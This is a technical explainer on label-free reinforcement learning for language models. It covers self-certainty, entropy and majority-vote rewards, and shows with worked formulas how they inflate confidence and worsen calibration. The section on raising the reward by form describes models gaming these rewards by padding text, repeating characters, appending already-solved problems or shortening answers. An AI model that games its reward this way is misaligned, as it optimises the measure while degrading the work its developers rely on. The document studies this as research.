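# Overconfidence and calibration loss in models rewarded for their own certainty

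## Confidence, calibration and training without labels

A language model can give each of its answers a confidence, which is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the answer is to be right. Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy. For example, 70% of all answers with a confidence of 0.7 should be right. A model is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy. Calibration matters because people and programs use confidence to decide which answers to accept and which to check or discard.

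Some recent methods improve a model without an answer key. The model answers each question several times, and training rewards the answers that the model is most confident in, or those that agree with most of the others. Accuracy often rises, at least at first. But the procedure never checks whether an answer is right, so training can raise confidence in a wrong answer as easily as in a right one.

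In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for its own certainty on single problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, on 25 random problems from MATH500 (a set of 500 competition mathematics problems), one problem at a time for 100 rounds. In each round the model wrote eight solutions. The reward for a solution was the average log-probability of its tokens, which is high when the model had little doubt about what to write next. On problems 222 and 422, the solution with the highest reward was nearly always wrong, and training made the model steadily surer of a wrong answer. Training changed whether the model's preferred answer was right on only three of the 25 problems. On the other 22, it strengthened the model's initial preference. An experiment with one small model and 25 problems cannot show how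 common the effect is, but it isolates the effect well because the reward depended only on the model's own certainty.

### Token probabilities and how GRPO changes them

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

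p(v) = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

Here zᵥ is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It can either take the most probable token each time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

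The entropy of the distribution at a given step, H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), measures how spread out the distribution is. With natural logarithms, entropy is 0.69 when two tokens each have probability 0.5, and 0.06 when one has 0.99 and the other has 0.01. It is zero when one token has all the probability.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the network so that responses with a high reward become more probable. Much of the work on label-free training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each sample relative to the other samples for the same question. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, use it in its usual form. The model samples a group of responses to one question, a reward function gives each response a score rᵢ, and GRPO turns the scores into advantages:

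Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The update raises the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. To keep the steps small, clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio in one update, and many versions add a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

If five of eight responses to a question end in 12 and three end in 15, and the reward is 1 for 12 and 0 for 15, the group's mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each response ending in 12 then has an advantage of +0.77, and each ending in 15 has −1.29. These advantages are the same whether 12 is rewarded because an answer key shows it is right or because it won a majority vote, in which case it may be wrong.

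Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, write out what one majority-vote update does in the simplest setting, a question with a fixed list of one-token answers and a separate logit for each. Without the division by the standard deviation, the logit of answer a changes by

η · (Nₐ/G) · (1[a is the rewarded answer] − f)

where G is the group size, Nₐ the number of samples with answer a, f the share of samples that earn the reward and η the step size. The bracketed 1[…] equals 1 for the rewarded answer and 0 for any other. In the example the logit of 12 rises by 0.234η and that of 15 falls by as much. If the two answers start at probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375, a single step with η = 1 (far larger than a real one) lifts 12 to 0.73. The next group will then probably contain more 12s.

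Dividing by the standard deviation gives each rewarded sample a larger advantage when fewer samples earn the reward. If a fraction f of the samples earn it, the advantage of each is √((1−f)/f), which is 0.77 when five of eight do and 1.73 when only two do. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that training without labels therefore strongly reinforces each sample of an answer that wins a scattered vote, where the vote is least reliable. Fewer samples receive this larger advantage, but their total advantage is still nearly as large as for a clear winner. Averaged over the group of eight, it is 0.43 for the two-vote winner and 0.48 for the five-vote winner.

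### Why train without labels

The standard way to train reasoning models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward depends on whether an answer passes a check for correctness. Zhao and colleagues note that these checks require expert solutions in mathematics, while programming requires thorough test suites and environments in which to run them. Labels also get harder to find as tasks become harder and more varied. Once a model is in use, it meets new questions that nobody has labelled, so any method that adapts it to those questions during use has to work without labels.

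Another motive for training without labels is the prospect of models that match or surpass human experts in a specialised field. He and colleagues argue that reliable answers to train on then become increasingly infeasible to obtain. If so, spending more on labelling would not solve the problem, and the reward would have to come from some other source.

Rewarding a model for its own certainty assumes that confident answers tend to be right. There is decent evidence for this. *RESTRAIN* (2025) reports that, for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on mathematics problems, the chance that the most frequent answer is correct falls almost linearly as its number of votes falls. Training on certainty can also improve accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-3B only for a measure of its own certainty, its score on MATH500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for the same model trained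 with the answer key. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, its score rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with the key brought no gain. Even training that rewards certainty about wrong answers may help on other problems. He and colleagues trained their model separately on six problems where the top-rewarded solution was mostly wrong, and its answers to two unrelated problems went from wrong to right.

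However, the assumption is weakest on hard questions, where label-free training would be most useful because labels are scarce and human judges are unreliable. Across the benchmarks in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty.

### Three kinds of confidence

Researchers use the word "confidence" for three different quantities, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

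Token-level confidence comes from the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens it writes. *TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) averages these probabilities over the whole response in one of its tests, whereas *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) averages them over the final answer alone. Damani and colleagues explain the poor calibration of the final-answer average by noting that a model usually settles on an answer while reasoning and then only copies it out, so the answer's tokens are close to certain even when the reasoning was shaky.

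Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model writes when asked how sure it is. Zhang and colleagues ask the model to write a decimal between 0 and 1 after its answer. The model generates this decimal like any other text, so it need not match the model's underlying probabilities. Without special training, the numbers tend to be very high. On AIME25, the 30 problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, Qwen3-8B stated an average confidence of 0.98, but only 19% of its answers were right.

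Answer frequency is the share of repeated samples for one question that end in the same answer. If 20 of 32 samples end in the answer 12, that answer has a frequency of 0.625. This measure pools all the lines of reasoning that lead to one answer, which the token probabilities of a single response cannot do, but it requires generating 32 responses instead of one.

Suppose the other 12 samples all end in 15. The model may well assign either number a token probability of 0.99 once its reasoning has reached it, and state a confidence of 0.95 in each. Token-level confidence and stated confidence then each add up to nearly 2 across two answers that cannot both be right, while the answer frequencies add up to 1. Answer frequency can still be misleading, because it measures how consistently the model reaches an answer, and a model can make the same mistake every time.

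All three kinds can rise on wrong answers. The single-problem runs of He and colleagues are an example with a reward based on token probabilities. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an example with answer frequency, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on AIME25 by majority vote. By the end, nearly all samples for a question agreed, almost all the agreed answers were wrong, and accuracy had fallen to zero. This is an extreme case, since the model solved under 1% of these problems before training.

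Right answers can also lose after starting with a majority of the votes. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct through majority-vote training on MATH500. On the problems that ended up degraded or wrong, the right answer received about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none in the last third.

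In a run by Zhang and colleagues, the model was also rewarded for stating a confidence close to its current answer frequency. On four problems from the 2024 examination, Qwen3-4B converged on a wrong answer and its stated confidence climbed toward 1.0. Stated confidence rose with answer frequency because the reward tied the two together, and it might not have risen otherwise.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

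Calibration is easily confused with discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so that answers at 0.9 are right 90% of the time, while discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with right answers scoring higher. In the formulas below, N is the number of answers, cᵢ is the confidence of answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

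Expected calibration error (ECE) measures level. It sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/N) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower values are better for both measures. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is lowest when the reported confidence equals the true probability of being right. It depends on both the overall level of confidence and how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

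AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ordering alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c of right > c of wrong) + ½ · P(c of right = c of wrong)

A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance level.

If a model gives ten answers, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with 0.6, and three in each group are right, its accuracy is 0.6 in both groups. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first group and zero in the second, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. For the Brier score, the answers at 0.9 contribute 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65 and those at 0.6 contribute 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.20, which gives 2.85/10 = 0.285. For AUROC, the six right and four wrong answers form 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence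 in six pairs, the wrong one does in another six, and the remaining twelve are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (6 + 6)/24 = 0.5. The model is overconfident, and its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

These two faults can occur separately. The table compares the example with two other ways of assigning confidence to ten answers, six of which are right. It uses ten bins of equal width.

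| Confidence assigned | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to five answers, 0.6 to five | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 to right answers, 0.95 to wrong ones | 0.974 | 0.374 | 0.361 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 to every answer | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

In the middle row, the confidence level is badly off but the ordering is perfect, so anyone who knew the cutoff could still discard every wrong answer. In the bottom row, calibration is perfect but confidence doesn't help in choosing between answers. The bottom row has the better Brier score, so that score alone doesn't show whether a model has lost calibration or ordering. Rescaling can't recover a lost ordering, but if the ordering survives, a correction fitted on a few labelled answers can repair the confidence level.

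Real models show the same split, even between two kinds of confidence in the same answers. Damani and colleagues used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and reached 63% accuracy. Token-level confidence in the final answers had an ECE of 0.36 and stated confidence had 0.37, so the two were about equally inflated. But token-level confidence had an AUROC of 0.72, while stated confidence had 0.50, which means it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A model with 63% accuracy would also get an ECE of exactly 0.37 if it stated a confidence of 1.0 for every answer.

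ECE depends on how answers are binned. If all five answers at 0.6 in the worked example had been right, separate bins would have gaps of 0.3 and 0.4, giving an ECE of 0.35. With a single wide bin, average confidence would be 0.75 and accuracy 0.8, giving an ECE of 0.05, because overconfidence in one group cancels most of the underconfidence in the other. Small test sets add noise, since a perfectly calibrated model shows gaps by chance when a bin holds few answers. Zhang and colleagues use ten bins and sample eight responses to each of the 30 problems in an AIME set, for a total of 240. Eight attempts at one problem tend to succeed or fail together, so small differences in ECE on such a set are unreliable.

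## The rewards that pay a model for being certain

When there is no answer key, the reward has to come from the model's own output. Five of the six rewards below depend on token probabilities, the sixth depends on answer frequency, and none uses the model's stated confidence.

In the formulas, a response has T tokens, pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at step t, yₜ is the token the model wrote at that step, and V is the vocabulary size.

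### The six formulas

The most direct choice is to reward low entropy. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, do this in a method called EM-RL. Its reward is the average entropy of the next-token distributions with a minus sign:

reward = −(1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

A response gets a higher reward when the model had few plausible options at each step. He et al. list another method, RENT, that uses the same formula.

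EM-RL also has a version that depends on the tokens the model actually wrote:

reward = (1/T) Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ)

This average log-probability is the reward from the single-problem runs described earlier. Researchers often call it trajectory-level entropy, because the log-probability of a whole response, averaged over many samples, is the negative of the entropy of the distribution over responses. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added the division by T, which was not in the original formula.

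Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, reward the probability of the whole response:

reward = p(y) = Πₜ pₜ(yₜ)

RLSC is derived from majority voting. The chance that two independent samples are identical is Σ p(y)², where p(y) is the model's probability of giving response y and the sum is over all possible responses. This equals the average of p(y) over samples. Raising it makes samples agree more often, with no need to extract answers and count them. However, the formula only counts word-for-word matches, so two different derivations of the answer 12 are a mismatch even though they would agree in a majority vote.

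Long responses have tiny probabilities. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Li and colleagues found that training went better when they added a small constant, such as 0.1, to the weight of every response. For a response of that length, the constant makes up nearly all of the weight, so the model's confidence hardly affects it.

Self-certainty is the reward in Intuitor, the method of Zhao and colleagues. It measures how far each next-token distribution is from the uniform distribution U, in which every token has probability 1/V:

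reward = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/(T·V)) Σₜ Σᵥ log(V · pₜ(v))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Written in logits, the value at one step is log Σ exp(zᵥ) minus the average logit minus log V. This is roughly how far the highest logits are above the average.

van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, use the gap between the two most probable tokens, and only within the final answer:

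gap = (1/M) Σ (largest probability − second-largest probability), over the M tokens of the answer

One measure of a model's certainty is the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely next tokens. A top token at 0.5 is a clear favourite if the second has 0.05, but not if it has 0.45. RLSF, a method that aims to improve calibration as well as accuracy, uses this gap indirectly. A frozen copy of the model writes ten responses to each question, each starting with a different one of its ten most probable first tokens. RLSF ranks the responses by their gaps and trains a separate reward model to predict which of two responses ranks higher. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model's scores.

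The majority-vote reward ignores token probabilities. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, define it as

rewardᵢ = 1 if aᵢ = a*, and 0 otherwise

where aᵢ is the final answer of sample i and a* is the most frequent answer. The model writes 64 responses for the vote and trains on 32 of them. The choice of training algorithm seems to matter little: Zuo and colleagues got closely matching accuracy curves with GRPO and two alternatives. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* combines the vote with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

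He and colleagues show that several of these formulas are versions of the cross-entropy −Σᵥ q(v) log p(v) between the model's distribution p and a reference distribution q. For negative entropy, q is p itself. For average log-probability, q puts all its weight on the token the model wrote. For self-certainty, q is uniform, so a token the model would never write counts as much as the most probable one.

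### A worked example with four tokens

The table illustrates the effect of the uniform reference with a vocabulary of four tokens. It gives four of the measures for a single step, assuming that the model writes the most probable token.

| Probabilities | Negative entropy | Self-certainty | Log-probability | Top-two gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.94 | 0.43 | −0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.17 | 2.08 | −0.03 | 0.96 |
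| 0.7, 0.298, 0.001, 0.001 | −0.62 | 2.46 | −0.36 | 0.40 |

The self-certainty of the top row is −¼ · (log 2.8 + 3 log 0.4) = 0.43. The model assigns a higher probability to its most likely token in the middle row than in the top row, and all four measures are higher too.

In the bottom row, the favourite again has a probability of 0.7, but one rival has almost all of the remaining probability. Log-probability is the same as in the top row, and the top-two gap is the smallest of the three. Yet self-certainty is the highest in the table, even higher than when the favourite is at 0.97. If the two leading tokens were digits of a final answer, the model would be split 70 to 30 between two answers while receiving the largest self-certainty reward.

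Self-certainty thus rewards a model for making unlikely tokens less likely, even when the top token becomes no more likely. Lowering the probability of each of the two tail tokens from 0.001 to 0.00001 and giving the difference to the rival raises self-certainty from 2.46 to 4.76, although the model's choice is practically unchanged. Self-certainty also has no upper limit, whereas negative entropy and log-probability can't exceed 0, and the gap can't exceed 1.

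### One Intuitor training step

Zhao and colleagues trained mainly on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, the collection from which MATH500 comes. In their standard setup, one update has four steps:

1. The model writes seven solutions to each of 128 problems, 896 in total.
2. The software computes the self-certainty of each solution from the current model's probabilities.
3. GRPO turns the seven scores for each problem into advantages. If the scores were 14.0, 14.2, 14.4, 14.6, 14.8, 15.0 and 15.2, their mean would be 14.6 and their standard deviation 0.4, so the advantages would run from −1.5 to +1.5 in steps of 0.5.
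4. GRPO updates the model with these advantages, and a penalty of 0.005 times the KL divergence from the starting model discourages drift.

This procedure differs from training with an answer key only in its reward, but that changes the effect of the normalisation. With a key, seven wrong solutions get equal rewards, so all their advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal. Self-certainty scores almost never tie, so even when all seven solutions are wrong, Intuitor reinforces the ones the model is most certain of. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, scores a hundred times closer together would give the same advantages.

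The update treats each score as a fixed number, so it makes high-scoring texts more probable but doesn't directly adjust the probabilities inside a text to increase its self-certainty. Zhao and colleagues also tried maximising self-certainty directly by gradient ascent, and accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

The KL penalty mattered mostly outside mathematics. For Qwen2.5-3B, removing it lowered the MATH500 score by only 1.4 percentage points but reduced the LiveCodeBench score from 15.3% to 8.1%, below that of the untrained model.

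### Accuracy gains in 2025

The accuracy gains that make these rewards attractive were reported mainly in 2025, on small models. Intuitor raised the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-7B from 63.6% to 75.0%, the same score as training with the answer key. It raised the score of Qwen2.5-14B from 67.4% to 77.0%, compared with 75.8% with the key, and that of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.6% to 47.6%, compared with 49.4% with the key. As a control, Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B random rewards, and its performance got much worse, so the content of the reward mattered.

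Other certainty rewards also brought gains. Agarwal and colleagues report that EM-RL on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or beat reinforcement learning with 60,000 labelled examples. Li and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH500 in at most 20 training steps. Zuo and colleagues used majority vote to raise the same model from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME problems, training it on the test questions without their answers.

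Some of this improvement is in presentation. Zhang and colleagues sorted the MATH500 responses of Qwen2.5-3B by whether the answer was right and whether it was in the required format. After 20 steps of training on self-certainty, right answers in the required format had risen from 260 to 288, but right answers in any format had slipped from 291 to 289, so the gain came from formatting. After 40 steps, the total number of right answers had fallen to 261 (the paper gives 235, but its breakdown adds up to 261). Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Intuitor took from 9.0% to 53.0% on MATH500, had likewise started by writing repetitive nonsense in response to chat-style prompts.

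Two studies disagree on how long the gains last. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, Qwen2.5-3B's MATH500 score rose from 52.4% to a peak of 58.3% after 20 steps, then fell to 45.4% after 80. Zhao and colleagues found that the same model held its peak through two passes over the same training problems, roughly 117 steps. It is unclear why the results differ, since both teams used the same number of problems per update, the same KL penalty, and a similar number of solutions per problem (eight and seven, respectively).

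### Why these rewards lower entropy

Zhang and colleagues prove three propositions about policy entropy, the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions over the text it writes. The simplest is that maximising the negative token entropy reward is the same as minimising policy entropy, because the reward's expected value is by definition minus the policy entropy.

The propositions for self-certainty and average log-probability need a simplified model called a tabular softmax policy. It has a separate logit for every possible output in every context, so changing one logit leaves all other contexts alone. For a small update in such a model,

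change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log p(a), Δz(a))

Here Δz(a) is the change in the logit of output a, and the covariance is over outputs drawn from p. Entropy falls when the update mostly raises the logits of outputs that were already probable.

The slope of self-certainty with respect to the logit of output a is p(a) − 1/V. Gradient ascent therefore raises the logit of every output with above-average probability, and raises that of the most probable output fastest. Entropy falls because the covariance between p and log p is positive unless the distribution is uniform, when it is zero. In the top row of the table, the slopes are 0.45 for the most probable output and −0.15 for each of the others. One step of size 1 would raise the most probable output's probability from 0.7 to 0.81 and reduce the entropy from 0.94 to 0.70.

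This proof differentiates self-certainty directly, an approach that collapsed when Zhao and colleagues tried it. Intuitor's update treats the score as fixed, so the proposition doesn't strictly apply to it.

For average log-probability, the proof also assumes natural policy gradient, an idealised algorithm that changes each logit in proportion to the advantage. The covariance is then between log p(y) and log p(y)/T. It can be negative only if the responses differ in length. Suppose a one-token response has probability 0.5 and ten responses of ten tokens have 0.05 each. The average log-probability is −0.69 for the short response and −0.30 for each long one. The update would move probability from the short response to the long ones, and entropy would rise.

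The propositions are therefore better evidence of a tendency than of what must happen in a real network, where contexts share weights. The measurements do agree with them. Policy entropy fell steadily under all three rewards in the training runs of Zhang and colleagues. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* also reports that about ten steps on a single unlabelled example shifted the logits to amplify tokens that already had a high probability. None of the three proofs refers to whether an output is right.

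### Raising the reward by form alone

Policy entropy is averaged over whatever text the model writes, so a model can lower it by writing more predictable text without becoming more certain about any part of the solution.

When the reward is whole-sequence probability, a model can easily raise it by writing less. A response of 20 tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of 0.12, while one of 300 tokens at 0.99 each has 0.05. The short response gets the higher reward even though the model was less sure of every token in it. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with this reward, and its answers became overly brief. When Zhao and colleagues used the logarithm of the same probability on Qwen2.5-3B, length and accuracy both fell sharply. Li and colleagues also noticed shorter answers after RLSC training, which they describe as concise reasoning, but they didn't measure the lengths. The formula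 would favour shorter answers whether or not the reasoning had improved.

Dividing by length removes this bias but lets a model raise its reward by padding. If a solution of 100 tokens has an average entropy of 0.5, adding 400 tokens of a repeated phrase with an entropy of 0.01 lowers the average to 0.108. He and colleagues found that rewarding either negative entropy or average log-probability led to repetitive text. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on negative entropy, the model produced the same character for every prompt after a few updates.

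Averaged rewards don't always make responses longer, since a short, predictable text also gets a high average reward. Zhang and colleagues saw some runs collapse with a sudden drop in response length. This kind of collapse ended Qwen2.5-3B's training within 20 steps when the reward was average log-probability, and within 40 when it was based on token entropy.

Self-certainty is also an average, and models have learned to raise it by adding unnecessary text. In one test, Zhao and colleagues computed the scores with a frozen copy of the starting model. Around the hundredth update, the model being trained learned to append an extra problem that was already solved. Response length jumped and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the current model computed the scores, and they conclude that updating the scorer prevents such exploitation. Their larger runs suggest that updating it isn't enough.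 With the current model as scorer, Qwen2.5-7B tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one. Training strengthened this tendency until they simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled more solutions.

Padding a response doesn't raise the reward from a majority vote, because only the final answer counts. A model could still earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question. In He and colleagues' comparison, majority vote and self-certainty degraded most slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass over the data. RLSF measures its gap on the answer alone, but its reward model scores the whole text. In van Niekerk and colleagues' examples, verbose explanations got lower scores.

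A subtler change in form is that the model hesitates less. Zhang and colleagues counted 14 words, such as "but", "wait" and "maybe", that tend to appear where the model's next-token entropy is high. During 80 steps of training on self-certainty, their frequency in Qwen3-1.7B's MATH500 responses fell from 0.054 to 0.034. This removed some checking along with wasteful hesitation.

In one example, Qwen3-1.7B had to find the remainder when a polynomial of degree ten is divided by x² − 1. Before it was trained on token entropy, the model found the right answer, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking it until it ran out of space. After 40 steps of this training, it gave that answer in a short, clean solution. After 80 steps, its solution was still short, but it added up the x terms wrongly and answered −5x + 3 without checking the sum.

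## Why confidence rises whether or not the answer is right

The six reward formulas use token probabilities, response lengths and vote counts, but not the true answer, so changing the answer key would not change any reward or update. Training can therefore favour right answers only to the extent that they already get more votes or higher certainty scores than wrong ones.

*TRUER* (2026) gives an example with 32 responses to one question. Eighteen end in the same wrong answer, ten in the right answer and four in other wrong answers. Under majority vote, the 18 earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The GRPO formula then gives each of the 18 an advantage of +0.88 and each of the other 14, including the ten right responses, −1.13. If the rewards had come from an answer key, each right response would have had an advantage of +1.48 and each wrong one −0.67.

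### The odds of the majority answer

He and colleagues derive how far such updates can move a model on one question. They start from the standard objective for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty:

maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the distribution over responses y that training adjusts, π_ref is a reference model, and β sets the cost of moving away from it. The distribution that maximises this objective is

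π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under majority vote, r is 1 for responses with the majority answer and 0 for the rest. The formula therefore multiplies the probability of every majority response by e^(1/β), leaves the others alone, and divides everything by Z. If the majority answer had a share p of the probability, its new share is p′ = p · e^(1/β)/Z, and the other answers together have (1 − p)/Z. Dividing one by the other removes Z:

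p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), because He and colleagues use the current model as the reference for the next round. With β = 1 the factor is 2.72, and a share of 0.40 rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 over three rounds, whether or not the majority answer is right. With an answer key, the same formula would multiply the odds of the right answer, even if it had only a few votes.

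In real training, each gradient step goes only part of the way to this optimum. Practical values of β are far below 1. Intuitor uses 0.005, which would make the factor e^200, so a single full round would give the majority answer nearly all the probability. The size of the gradient steps therefore limits how fast probability shifts to the majority answer much more than β does.

In real training, a KL penalty usually measures distance from the starting model, not from the previous round's model. If the same answer keeps winning, its odds can then grow by a factor of e^(1/β) over the whole run, rather than in each round. With β = 1, a share of 0.40 would stop at 0.64. With β = 0.005, the ceiling is so close to 1 that it makes no difference. This may be why a penalty of that size delayed collapse by only about 40 steps when He and colleagues added it to majority-vote training. Their own explanation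 is that the reward and the penalty pull in opposite directions, so training oscillates between them.

### Does the share reach 1?

He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share converges to 1, and that the remaining gap eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. The proof assumes that the same answer wins the vote in every round. The theorem in the main text also assumes that the winner's share rises in every round, but these conditions don't guarantee convergence to 1. A share that goes from 0.40 to 0.50, 0.55, and 0.575, gaining half as much each time, rises forever without passing 0.60. The proof in the appendix uses the stronger condition that every update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum.

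The stronger condition fails in the simplest softmax model. In the one-token setting of Hwang and colleagues, each update raises the logit of a majority answer with share p by about ηp(1 − p), which approaches 0 as p approaches 1. The share still tends to 1, as in the theorem, but not at the theorem's rate. The remaining gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of updates, so making it ten times smaller takes about ten times as many updates.

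He and colleagues tested the prediction on four MATH500 problems, training on each separately with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answers started with shares between 7% and 15% and reached between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps. Each problem kept the same majority answer throughout. Growth was fastest in the middle, as the p(1 − p) rule implies. On problem 146, the odds rose by a factor of 1.6 from step 1 to step 5, 10.7 from step 15 to step 20, and about 2 from step 45 to step 50.

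The assumption of a stable majority is more doubtful in ordinary training, where a vote may have only eight samples. It failed in Lin and colleagues' Llama runs, where right answers lost an early majority. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* distinguishes the answer that a model would give most often in unlimited sampling from the answer that wins a finite vote. A larger vote is more likely to pick the model's most frequent answer, so it improves accuracy only if that answer is right. With two possible answers, the most frequent one is wrong whenever a sample has less than a 50% chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, increasing the vote from three samples to 65 reduces the error rate from 35% to about 5%. If it is 40%, the same increase raises the error rate from 65% to about 95%.

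More samples per question also sped up collapse. The majority-vote runs by He and colleagues collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 steps with 16. Runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass over the data.

Once every sample in a group agrees, all the advantages are zero and the question no longer contributes to training. If the samples agree on a wrong answer, the question can't help correct it, because no samples with the right answer are left to reward. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* calls this false-popular mode collapse, and proposes giving extra votes to responses whose calculations pass a check by code.

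### Rewards based on token probabilities

The majority-vote formula makes the majority answer more frequent without directly changing the balance among responses that reach it. If a model produces three derivations of the answer 12 in the ratio 5:3:2, that ratio stays the same in the theorem's limit, so the next-token distributions need not become certain. In He and colleagues' training runs, however, majority vote also reduced token entropy, and did so faster than training with an answer key.

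Rewards based on token probabilities depend on the text itself. For average log-probability, exp(r/β) equals π(y)^(1/(βT)), where T is the number of tokens. Each round therefore raises the ratio between the probabilities of two equally long responses to the power 1 + 1/(βT). If that power is 2, a ratio of 1.5 becomes 2.25, then 5.1, then 25.6 over three rounds. A small initial preference thus becomes a large one, whichever response is right.

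This argument is less general than the one for majority vote. It assumes that more probable responses earn higher rewards, which can fail under average log-probability when responses differ in length. He et al. exclude self-certainty from their proof sketch because it is measured against a uniform distribution, which breaks the same condition. When they trained on self-certainty at a sampling temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more common, confidence didn't rise as expected. Entropy stayed high, and accuracy was lower than at a temperature of 1. These rewards usually raise confidence, but the effect depends on the training settings.

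### From rising confidence to calibration error

Suppose a model faces two equally large sets of questions, and its confidence in its most common answer to a question is the share of its samples that give that answer. In one set, this share is 0.8 and the most common answer is right 80% of the time. In the other, the share is 0.4 and the most common answer is right 40% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its average confidence and the accuracy of its most common answers are both 0.6.

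Majority-vote training pushes both shares towards 1. If the majority answers don't change, their accuracy stays at 0.6, so ECE rises from 0 to 0.4 and the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.40. AUROC falls from 0.71 to 0.5, because all the answers now have the same confidence. More generally, the final ECE equals the error rate of the majority answers, however well calibrated the model was at the start.

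Accuracy can still improve if users take one random response per question. If questions with a wrong majority yield no right samples, a random response before training has a 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.40 chance of being right. After convergence, every response gives the majority answer, so the chance is 0.60. The table shows the example over three full rounds with β = 1.

| Round | Share, first set | Share, second set | Accuracy of one response | Accuracy of majority answer | ECE |
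|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The accuracy of single responses rose steadily while calibration got worse in every round, so anyone who tracked only accuracy would have seen only progress. The accuracy gain is smaller when wrong majorities displace more right samples. If half of the minority responses on questions with a wrong majority had been right, accuracy would have started at 0.50 and the gain would have been half as large, but ECE would have risen by the same amount.

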